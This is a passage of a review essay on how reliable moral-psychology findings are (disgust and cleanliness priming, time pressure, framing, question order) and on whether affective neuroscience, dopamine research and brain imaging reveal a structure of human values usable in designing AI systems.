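| Recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating | 0.48 | 229 | −0.04 | 4,674 |

Schnall objected in *Clean Data* that the cleanliness replications had a ceiling effect. In the first replication, 38% of the answers from people who had not seen the cleanliness words were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in the original study. A person who has already chosen "extremely wrong" can't give a harsher rating, so the ratings could fail to show a real difference between the groups.

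Johnson and colleagues replied in a rejoinder published alongside Schnall's commentary. They still found no effect after removing, one story at a time, everyone who had chosen the top answer. The scales were also sensitive enough to show that women judged more harshly than men, with a *d* of 0.41 in one study and 0.69 in the other. A further online experiment with 736 students gave a *d* of −0.05. The reply is convincing, although Schnall doubts that the sentence task works online, where nobody supervises it.

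FORRT lists seven replications of the cleanliness study, of which three failed, three succeeded and one was unclear. One of the successes, *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* (Huang, 2014), found that words about cleanliness made judgments milder only among people who put little effort into the task. This would matter to companies whose raters skim, though a better reason to remove those raters is that they also misread questions.

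Other research on washing is also disputed. *Wipe it off*, a meta-analysis of the psychological causes and effects of cleansing, puts the average effect at about 0.32, or between 0.10 and 0.33 after various corrections for bias. *The role of meta-analysis and preregistration in assessing the evidence* objects that researchers' flexible analyses inflated such averages, and that preregistered replications found no effect. *The Relationship Between Immorality And Cleansing* (2018) finds an average effect of 0.17 for the reverse claim, that thinking about wrongdoing makes people want to wash, but the effect isn't significant in studies by independent laboratories.

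Background colour doesn't seem to affect moral judgments either. In *"Black and White" thinking*, a study of 111 people, Zarkadi and Schnall (2012) reported that people judged a dilemma more extremely when they saw it against a black-and-white background. Vezirian, Sarda and colleagues tested this with French speakers in *"Black-and-White" thinking*, and FORRT records that background colour had no influence among 8,602 participants.

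The cheating replication found almost no effect of a moral reminder (*d* = −0.04), but there was little cheating for a reminder to prevent. In the original study, students who recalled books and could cheat claimed 1.16 more grids than those whose work the researchers could check. In the replication, the gap was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. The result is therefore strong evidence against the original experiment but only weak evidence against moral reminders in general. Medical Xpress (2018) reports two possible reasons for the different outcome: students in the replication took the test in smaller groups, and they may have known more about research on dishonesty. A company that wants honest work from its raters would still do better to check some of it than to add a moral reminder to the instructions.

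### Quick decisions and cooperation

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. Participants in groups of four chose how much money to put into a common pot. Those who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait. If cooperation is people's first impulse, hurried raters might also prefer more generous answers from a chatbot.

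Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories in 2017. About two-thirds of the hurried participants missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as the original study did, the hurried group contributed 10.4 percentage points more. When they included everyone, the difference was −0.4 points, compared with 8.6 in the original data.

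Leaving out the slow participants undoes the random assignment. Suppose generous people read faster. Excluding those who miss the deadline then removes mostly selfish people from the hurried group and almost nobody from the other group. The hurried group will look more generous even though the deadline hasn't changed anyone's decision. A company that discards the answers of raters who miss a deadline could make the same mistake.

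The full data therefore do not support the claim that haste makes people cooperate. Tinghög and colleagues likewise found in experiments that time pressure did not change how often people gave to charity.

### Mood and group loyalty

The evidence on mood is thinner. In 2006, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed 79 people either a comedy sketch or a dull documentary before asking them about the footbridge case. Ten of the 41 who had watched the comedy approved of the push, compared with three of the other 38. The difference depends on so few people that the true effect could be large, small or absent, and a developer shouldn't plan around it.

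The same two researchers studied moral hypocrisy in 2007. Participants could give themselves a short, easy task and leave a stranger with a long, tedious one. Those who took the easy task judged their own behavior to be fairer than observers judged the same behavior in somebody else. People were also more forgiving when the selfish person belonged to their own group, even though the researchers had created the groups for the experiment.

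*Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson et al., 2024) reports two online tests of the claim about groups, the first with 610 Americans in artificial groups and the second with 606 Democrats and Republicans. The original findings did not replicate, but participants did favour their own side in the artificial groups and judged political opponents more harshly. So who the wrongdoer is can still affect a rating, especially when politics is involved. This fits Voelkel and Brandt's finding that people endorse moral values more strongly when the people affected are on their own side.

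### Wording and order

Several effects of how researchers ask a question have replicated much better. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. When one treatment would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble that might save everybody. When the researchers described the same treatment as letting 400 people die, only 22% preferred it. The first Many Labs project, which Klein and colleagues published in 2014, repeated this with over 6,000 people and found an effect size of about 0.6, roughly half the original but still substantial.

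Part of the effect may arise because people can read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. This hardly matters to a developer, because raters who interpret a question differently will also give different ratings.

Kelsey McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgments in which researchers described the same outcome in positive or negative terms. When separate groups saw the two versions, the average effect was 0.50. A correction for publication bias reduced it to 0.22, whereas a similar correction eliminated the effect of disgust. If half of the raters approve of an action under one description, an effect of 0.22 means about 59% will approve under the other.

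The order of questions can matter too. Many Labs asked Americans whether their country should admit North Korean reporters, either before or after asking whether North Korea should admit American ones. People were more willing to admit the North Koreans when that question came second (an effect size of about 0.3), probably because the first question reminded them of fairness. The later answer may therefore be the more considered one. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral scenarios changed professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, so hiring experts wouldn't remove order effects.

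However, Klein and colleagues failed to replicate one well-known order effect, the claim that asking people about their relationship before asking about their life as a whole makes the two answers agree more closely.

### Why the theory of moral emotion remains open

The idea that emotions cause moral judgments could still be true even though the bitter drink didn't make judgments harsher. It predicts harsher judgments only if the drink disgusts people and they mistake the disgust for a reaction to the story. The replication confirmed that the drink disgusts people, but they may not make that mistake, because people who have just swallowed something vile know why they feel disgusted. Disgust or anger at the act itself could still influence how wrong people think it is, and experiments with drinks don't test that.

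Landy and Goodwin distinguish three claims: seeing wrongdoing makes people feel disgust, unrelated disgust makes them condemn wrongdoing more harshly, and disgust alone can make a harmless act seem wrong. Reasonable evidence supports the first claim, although people often say "disgusted" when they mean angry. Tests of the third claim found an average effect of 0.21, but there were only 13 tests, and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

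The experiments with drinks and smells mainly tested the second claim. Landy and Goodwin consider such experiments arguably the best evidence that emotion causes moral judgment, so the broader theory has lost important support, though it may still be true. Its defenders now need evidence about emotions people feel towards the act they are judging.

### Which influences to control

A company that collects ratings can ignore the smell of the room and the colours on the screen. If half of its raters felt disgusted while they worked, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would move the average rating by about 0.055 standard deviations. With 100 raters, chance differences in who takes part typically move the average by 0.1 standard deviations.

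Filtering out disgust could do more harm than leaving it in. If people feel disgusted because they think an act is wrong, discounting their ratings means discounting some of the strongest objections. Removing raters who are easily disgusted would also exclude people who are consistently stricter than average, and the evidence doesn't show that their judgments are mistaken.

Wording and order are worth controlling for, and doing so takes little effort. The company can randomise the order of the questions and give each rater one of two descriptions of the same outcome. For questions about politics, it can swap the parties and check whether the ratings change.

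Randomising the wording and order of questions stops any one version from biasing all the ratings, but the average of two conflicting results isn't necessarily what people think. If most raters approve of a policy when it is described as saving 200 people and reject it when it is described as letting 400 die, the company should show them both descriptions and ask again. A system that records only the average would wrongly treat the question as settled.

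The wording and order of questions can shift moral ratings enough to require controls, and sometimes so can the group identity of the people in the questions. But the evidence does not justify building a system to filter out the effects of disgust, mood or subtle cues.

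## What brain research establishes about human values

Some researchers assume that brain research has uncovered a basic structure of human values, which a designer could build into a machine as its starting assumptions about what people value. Sarma and Hay's 2016 proposal depends on this assumption. Sarma and colleagues later summarised the proposal's account of human values as a combination of motives that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history.

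The mammalian part of the scheme comes from affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions, and lists seven motives: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. Sarma and colleagues suggest that values may rest on emotions. If values do, and if the emotions come from circuits that all mammals inherit, a machine could start out knowing the seven motives and learn the rest from observation. A second version of the scheme adds motives that take a specifically human form, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts.

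Neuroscience could help a machine infer what people value from fewer observations, provided the findings are right. Suppose a household robot sees a mother leave her dinner whenever her baby cries. She may care about the baby, or she may only want the noise to stop. Suppose also that each later observation, such as her looking in on the baby while it sleeps, is twice as likely if she cares. A robot that starts with no preference between the explanations needs five such observations to be 95% sure that she cares. If neuroscience leads it to start by treating care as ten times as likely as the alternative, it needs only one. If mistaken findings lead it to start with the opposite odds, it needs eight.

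More recent work has the same aim but is more selective. A survey of neuroscience for AI safety by Mineault and colleagues includes a proposal to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that the brain learns to reduce, by combining artificial neural networks, inverse reinforcement learning and comparisons between species. Mineault and colleagues call many of the survey's proposals embryonic. They also advise copying only useful traits, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, rather than the whole human mind, because people wage war and favour their own families and groups.

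### Inherited emotions or constructed ones

The seven motives were identified by Jaak Panksepp, who gave affective neuroscience its name. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011), he writes their names in capitals to distinguish the brain systems from the everyday words. His main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pass a weak electric current through a small spot below the cortex of an animal's brain. Depending on the spot, the animal may attack, flee or explore. It also returns to places where it received some kinds of stimulation and avoids places where it received others, which suggests that the current produces a good or bad feeling as well as a movement.

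The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued in 2006 that anger, sadness and fear are not natural kinds, or categories that exist whether or not anyone recognises them. On her account, the basic feelings are just pleasant or unpleasant, and people use learned concepts to construct particular emotions from them. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, Panksepp (2007) objected that she relied on correlational evidence from brain scans and bodily measurements, and that only about 2% of her references were to research on animal emotion.

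Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, in *Of Mice and Men*, replied with objections to each of the seven systems.

| System | Typical behaviour | Objection by Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PLAY | Rough-and-tumble play | Nobody has worked out the circuit |
| RAGE | Attack | The behaviours are too varied to form one category |
| FEAR | Freezing, fleeing | The circuit exists, but the behaviour may not be emotional |
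| PANIC/GRIEF | Crying when separated | The circuit exists, but the behaviour may not be emotional |
| SEEKING | Exploring, anticipating | The circuit exists, but the behaviour may not be emotional |
| CARE | Nursing and retrieving young | The circuit exists, but may not produce a distinct feeling |
| LUST | Mating | The circuit exists, but may not produce a distinct feeling |

They also dispute the stimulation experiments, citing a 1973 review by the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein. He reported that electrodes in seemingly the same place often produce different behaviour in different animals, and that electrodes in very different places can produce the same behaviour. Human patients mostly reported general moods, such as feeling relaxed or tense, and sometimes laughed without feeling any pleasure.

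Panksepp has a reasonable explanation for why brain scans don't show his systems clearly. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. People have to lie still in the scanner, so they can't sob or lash out, and the circuits he describes are small, slow and intertwined. But this only explains why the evidence might be missing. In *Additional Corrections for Barrett et al. (2007)*, Panksepp still maintained that the raw feeling is part of the activity of the instinctive circuits, and complained that his opponents had misrepresented him.

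Newer scanning studies haven't settled the matter. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a dataset in which earlier researchers had matched 34 emotions to patterns of brain activity. Using a method that made fewer assumptions about what the patterns should look like, they found large differences between individuals and did not find the original matches. Barrett was one of the researchers and her theory predicts this result, so it deserves an independent check. But it does show that the answer can depend on the assumptions in the analysis.

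Adolphs (2026) offers a possible compromise in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* by separating emotional states from emotion concepts. A state of fear coordinates freezing, fleeing, heart rate and attention, and depends on circuits below the cortex that all vertebrates share in some form. People use the concept of fear, which depends on the cortex, to recognise and describe that state. Adolphs thinks Barrett's theory is really about concepts.

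Adolphs's best example is a patient known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, on both sides of her brain. She handled snakes and spiders without fear and didn't learn to fear a signal that came before something unpleasant, but she could explain well what fear is and what causes it. Adolphs remarks that a large language model would have this kind of knowledge. But S.M. did panic in a 2013 experiment when she inhaled air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, so the amygdala is necessary for some kinds of fear but not all.

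The compromise also depends on how emotion is defined. Adolphs counts something as an emotion if it plays the right role in controlling behaviour, whether or not anyone feels it, while Barrett and colleagues deny that a circuit for freezing is automatically a circuit for fear. Still, the two sides disagree less about behaviour than about feelings. *Affect before diagnosis* points out that Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown, who think conscious emotion arises in the cortex, accept that circuits below it drive defensive behaviour. This point of agreement is fairly secure, and it is the part useful to a designer who wants to predict what people will do.

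The list is less secure. Adolphs considers the brain's reward system a broad mechanism for motivation and learning and doubts that it is an emotion. If he is right, something like SEEKING would come off the list. Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejects the idea of a few basic emotions. He classifies emotions by the reward or punishment involved, how it comes about and what the person can do about it, which produces a much longer list.

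Panksepp's own theory raises a bigger problem for Sarma and Hay's proposal. He thinks the inherited systems respond to very few things at first. A young rat's fear system responds to pain, sudden sounds and the smell of cats, but the rat learns to fear the sight of a cat only after a cat has threatened it. If human systems develop in the same way, a machine can't infer from the CARE system whether people care about strangers, animals or future generations, and most moral disagreement is about questions like these. Language models already learn from their training text that people care for their children and fear pain.

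### How dopamine neurons respond to reward

Research on how brains learn from reward has stronger evidence behind it. Its central quantity is the reward prediction error:

δ = *r* − *V*

where *r* is the reward received and *V* is the reward expected. Suppose a monkey hears a tone and expects two drops of juice. If five drops arrive, δ is +3. If two arrive, it is 0, and if none arrive, it is −2. The monkey raises its expectation after a positive error and lowers it after a negative one. This is the same difference that drives the rule for learning to avoid shoving in the learning-based version of Greene's account.

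In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many neurons that release dopamine behave as if they were calculating this number. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in their recordings from macaques fired more after an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and kept firing at the same rate when a reward arrived as expected. They also responded to an unexpected signal that a reward was coming. In temporal difference learning, the version of the theory the researchers used, such a signal counts as better than expected even before the reward arrives, because it raises the expected value of what comes next.

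Others have manipulated dopamine neurons to test whether their signals act as prediction errors. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the rat learns little about the tone. The rat already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the new signal. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors likely one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

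They also think the theory will need major changes or may have to be abandoned. Some dopamine neurons don't respond to prediction errors at all. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple formula predicts no response. Later work found that dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, and that dopamine helps animals learn connections between events when there is no reward. Small changes to the theory can explain the steady rise, but learning without reward is harder to explain because it suggests that dopamine signals surprises about the world in general, not only about how rewarding it is.

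Another challenge comes from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds after each reward before the next tone and got 50 pairings of tone and reward a day. The other waited 600 seconds and got six. The first group needed an average of 94 pairings to learn the connection, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned in about the same total time, although the first had about ten times as many pairings.

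Standard models treat the amount an animal learns from each pairing as an adjustable setting, so they don't predict this. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model in which a reward makes the brain look back for whatever came before it. An experiment by Qian and colleagues seemed to support forward-looking learning instead. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes that interpretation because the animals may have treated different signals for the same reward as interchangeable, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

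Temporal difference learning came from computer science before anyone found it in the brain, so engineers can keep using it even if dopamine turns out to do something else. More importantly, its formula contains no information about what people value, so the designer has to supply the reward, *r*. The same equation describes a monkey learning to get juice, a volunteer who comes to enjoy helping at a shelter, and a gambler who can't leave the casino.

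### A common scale for different goods

People compare things that have little in common, such as an evening with friends and higher pay. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by converting different goods into a common currency. The best evidence for this comes from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

In a typical experiment, people say how much they would pay for various items, and researchers look for brain activity that rises and falls with those amounts. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes one by Vikram Chib and colleagues, who found that activity in one part of the vmPFC tracked the value of money, trinkets and snacks. Meta-analyses support the finding. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* cites one in which several regions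 responded to the value of rewards in general, but only the vmPFC did so for every type of reward when each was analyzed separately.

A researcher who sees activity in the vmPFC can't conclude from that alone that the person is valuing something, because the region does other things as well. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined results from 466 fMRI experiments. Regions that respond to value overlapped considerably with the default mode network, which is more active when people have no outside task and let their minds wander. The overlap included the central part of the vmPFC.

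People also seem to work out part of an option's value while they are choosing, rather than relying only on fixed values stored in the brain. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, researchers used people's choices to estimate how the value of each option changed during the experiment. These revised values predicted vmPFC activity better than the original ones. When the analysis used only the original values, their link to the vmPFC was not statistically significant after correction for searching the whole brain. This fits the unstable answers that Boerstler and colleagues found when they asked about kidney patients, and it makes brain scans less promising as a way to find a person's settled preferences.

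Nearly all of this evidence is about food, money and small purchases. Generalizing from it to values such as justice or loyalty would be a large step, even if the same brain region turned out to be active for those too.

### What the first moral scans compared

In their 2001 study of moral judgment, Greene and colleagues ran two experiments with nine people in each. They compared brain activity during personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, with activity during impersonal ones, such as the switch case. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, which researchers at the time associated with emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with working memory.

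Quinlan and Cohen object that this distinguishes between types of story rather than types of response. The scans did not show that people who approved of a sacrifice used different brain areas from people who rejected it. Personal dilemmas might have produced different brain activity because they were more vivid, more violent or harder to read, regardless of how people reached their answers.

In 2004, Greene and colleagues compared responses within difficult personal dilemmas. When people accepted the harm, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper side of the frontal lobes that helps with abstract reasoning and self-control. That result supports the dual-process account, and the objection to the 2001 study doesn't apply to it. But accepting the harm was also associated with more activity in part of the posterior cingulate, one of the areas Greene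 had linked to emotion. He concluded that thinking and feeling were less simply divided than he had suggested. Quinlan and Cohen think the theory can be made to fit any result.

Both studies also rely on reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a region that a particular mental process is taking place. How much this can show depends on what else activates the region. Suppose an area is active in 80% of tasks that involve emotion and 40% of tasks that don't. If we begin by thinking emotion is as likely as not, activity in that area raises the probability to

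0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

This is some evidence, but with a one-in-three chance of being wrong, it is a poor basis for a theory. The areas that were more active for personal dilemmas belong largely to the default mode network. According to Quinlan and Cohen, newer research links that network to how much detail people hold in mind, not to the emotional tone of an experience. That would explain the 2001 results quite differently.

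In 2023, Frederic Hopp and colleagues used a more powerful method to look for the moral foundations in the brain. They scanned 64 people who were judging short stories about moral violations and about breaches of ordinary social convention. Average activity didn't reveal a separate area for each foundation. Moral stories of every kind activated areas that people use to think about other minds more strongly than the conventional stories did. But a program could distinguish the foundations by the pattern of activity across many small areas. The responses also varied with people's political views.

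The results from Hopp and colleagues are good evidence that brains represent stories about cruelty and stories about disloyalty differently, as we would expect, since the stories have different content. A program might also distinguish stories about burglary from stories about fraud, but that wouldn't show that burglary and fraud are basic divisions of morality. Hopp and colleagues started with the moral foundations and looked for matching patterns, so their results can't show that those are the right categories, or that there are five or six of them.

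### Patients with brain damage

A brain scan can show that a region is active during a judgment but not that the judgment depends on it, which studies of people with brain damage can test. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and twelve healthy people. The first group was much more likely to approve of harming someone to save more people in difficult personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case. They judged the impersonal dilemmas much as the other groups did, so they had not simply become indifferent to harm.

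Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues reported a similar result in the same year, and at least two later studies had similar results. Greene's explanation is that the patients lack the emotional reaction that makes other people reject the push. Koenigs's patients did have weaker emotional responses, as measured by changes in how well their skin conducted electricity.

The explanation has two difficulties. In another 2007 study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with vmPFC damage were more likely than others to reject an unfair share of money, which looks more like anger than a lack of feeling. Quinlan and Cohen also describe a dispute about which frontal areas were damaged. Critics argued that the damage included an area Greene had connected with cost-benefit reasoning, so his theory should have predicted fewer cost-benefit responses. Greene replied that without the emotional reaction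 there was no conflict for that area to resolve, and that the patients still had the area that does the reasoning. He may be right, but he gave this explanation after seeing the results.

Damage elsewhere in the brain seems to have the opposite effect. In 2016, Cornelia McCormick and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for remembering and for imagining future events, gave more rule-based responses than healthy people. Mieke Verfaellie and colleagues found something similar in 2021. In 2022, Jack van Honk and colleagues reported the same shift in people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, which helps people choose actions based on their expected results. These findings fit the idea that cost-benefit judgment involves picturing an action's consequences.

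Carl Craver and colleagues, however, tested people with hippocampal damage in 2016 and found that they made ordinary moral judgments. These patients had trouble imagining their own future, but they still gave more rule-based responses when they pictured themselves in the story, as healthy people do. Moral judgment apparently doesn't depend on the hippocampus, at least in some people.

Small samples could explain the conflict. Very few people have damage limited to one of these structures, so researchers test the few they can find. With six patients and twelve comparison participants, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. A smaller effect will appear in some studies and not in others. Patients also differ in how far the damage extends and how their brains have adapted since.

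The vmPFC result is the strongest of these findings because several studies agree and the effect is large. It shows that ordinary reactions to the footbridge case depend on this brain region. A designer can't learn from it whether the judgments of patients with vmPFC damage are better or worse than other people's. A utilitarian might say the damage removed a prejudice and a Kantian might say it removed a moral perception, even if they agreed about every fact in the studies.

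### How far to trust a brain scan

Several large projects have measured how reliable brain imaging results are. To test whether a person's scan gives the same result on another day, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues (2020) pooled 90 experiments in which 1,008 people did the same task in a scanner at least twice. The average reliability was 0.40, where 1 would mean no random error. In new analyses of eleven common tasks, reliability ranged from 0.07 to 0.49.

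As with questionnaires, this much noise makes real associations look weaker. If the judgments had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 between activity in a region and a person's moral judgments would appear as about 0.17. The problem is much smaller when studies compare tasks, as Greene did with personal and impersonal dilemmas, because a task can reliably activate a region in nearly everyone even when the differences between people are noise.

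The way researchers analyse brain scans adds further uncertainty. In a 2020 project led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people who had accepted or refused gambles, and tested the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way. Several hypotheses were about the vmPFC, so the project bears directly on the common value signal. In one group of participants, 84% of the teams found that vmPFC activity fell as the possible loss grew, but only 37% found that it rose with the possible gain.

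The teams disagreed less than these figures suggest. Most of their maps of brain activity were similar before the teams decided which results counted as significant, and the combined maps showed consistent activity. Even so, a reader who saw only one team's paper could not tell which of its conclusions the other teams would have rejected.

Studies that link differences between brains to differences between people need the largest samples. Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) measured correlations between brain features and traits such as mental ability in data from about 50,000 people. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. A study needs about 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, and about 2,200 for the same chance of detecting one of 0.06. The typical study had 25 people. With so few, chance alone can move a correlation by 0.5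 in either direction, so two honest teams could easily report opposite results.

Researchers have since answered some of these criticisms. Philip Kragel and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a pattern of activity across many brain areas can be far more reliable than the average activity in one. Tamas Spisak and colleagues showed in 2023 that studies using such patterns can sometimes replicate with a few hundred participants. Leon Ooi and colleagues reported in 2025 that scanning each person for about 30 minutes, instead of the usual 10, predicts individual traits better for the same money. These improvements help only new studies, and the best-known brain-scanning studies of moral judgment are old and small.

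Nobody can currently learn a user's moral views from a brain scan with useful accuracy. For an AI developer, asking the user works better and takes little effort.

### Why finding a value signal does not say what people value

Another obstacle, which better scanners would not remove, is that the information about what people value comes from their answers and choices rather than from the scan. To find the common value signal, researchers first ask people what they want, or watch what they choose, and then look for brain activity that matches. The scan shows where the brain processes what people value.

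*Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* compared patients with anorexia to healthy participants. The two groups valued particular foods very differently. Yet once the researchers took each person's own ratings into account, they found no difference between the groups in how vmPFC activity followed value. The signal was weak and the comparison imprecise, so they could have missed a real difference. But if the result is right, the same activity can accompany a desire for a slice of cake in one person and a desire to avoid it in another.

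The example also shows why a value signal doesn't establish what people should value. Many patients with anorexia would say that their food choices harm them and that they wish they wanted something else. Addiction raises the same issue. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a theory that addictive drugs produce prediction errors that never shrink, so the brain keeps raising the drug's value however often the person takes it. A machine that used the brain's reward signal to measure what is good for someone would supply the drug to a person with an addiction.

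Mineault and colleagues avoid this by copying only selected traits, but someone has to choose which ones. People inherit tendencies towards both care and rage, and the circuits for both are equally natural. A designer who builds in care and leaves out rage does so because care is usually better, which the designer already knew without neuroscience.

The cultural part of Sarma and Hay's scheme has the opposite weakness, because brain research offers little evidence about it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for mistaking their own abstractions about human values for real phenomena, and for ignoring anthropology, which has perhaps the most evidence about what people in different places value. The criticism applies here. "Care" may correspond to a real brain circuit, but a system that advises a family on whether an elderly parent should move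 into a nursing home needs information about what that family thinks children owe their parents.

A designer can still make modest use of the biology. People almost everywhere avoid pain, defend themselves against threats, look after their young and want company, and evidence from other mammals makes it less likely that these are quirks of one culture. A robot could reasonably start by assuming that a mother who goes to her crying baby cares about it, but the assumption should be weak enough to change quickly. If the household robot initially treated care as only twice as likely as the alternative, it would need four observations to infer her motive if the assumption was right and six if it was wrong, compared with five for a robot with no starting assumption.

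Brain research provides evidence for a few widely shared drives and partly explains how brains learn from reward, but it has not found a structure of human values that a designer could safely build into an AI system.
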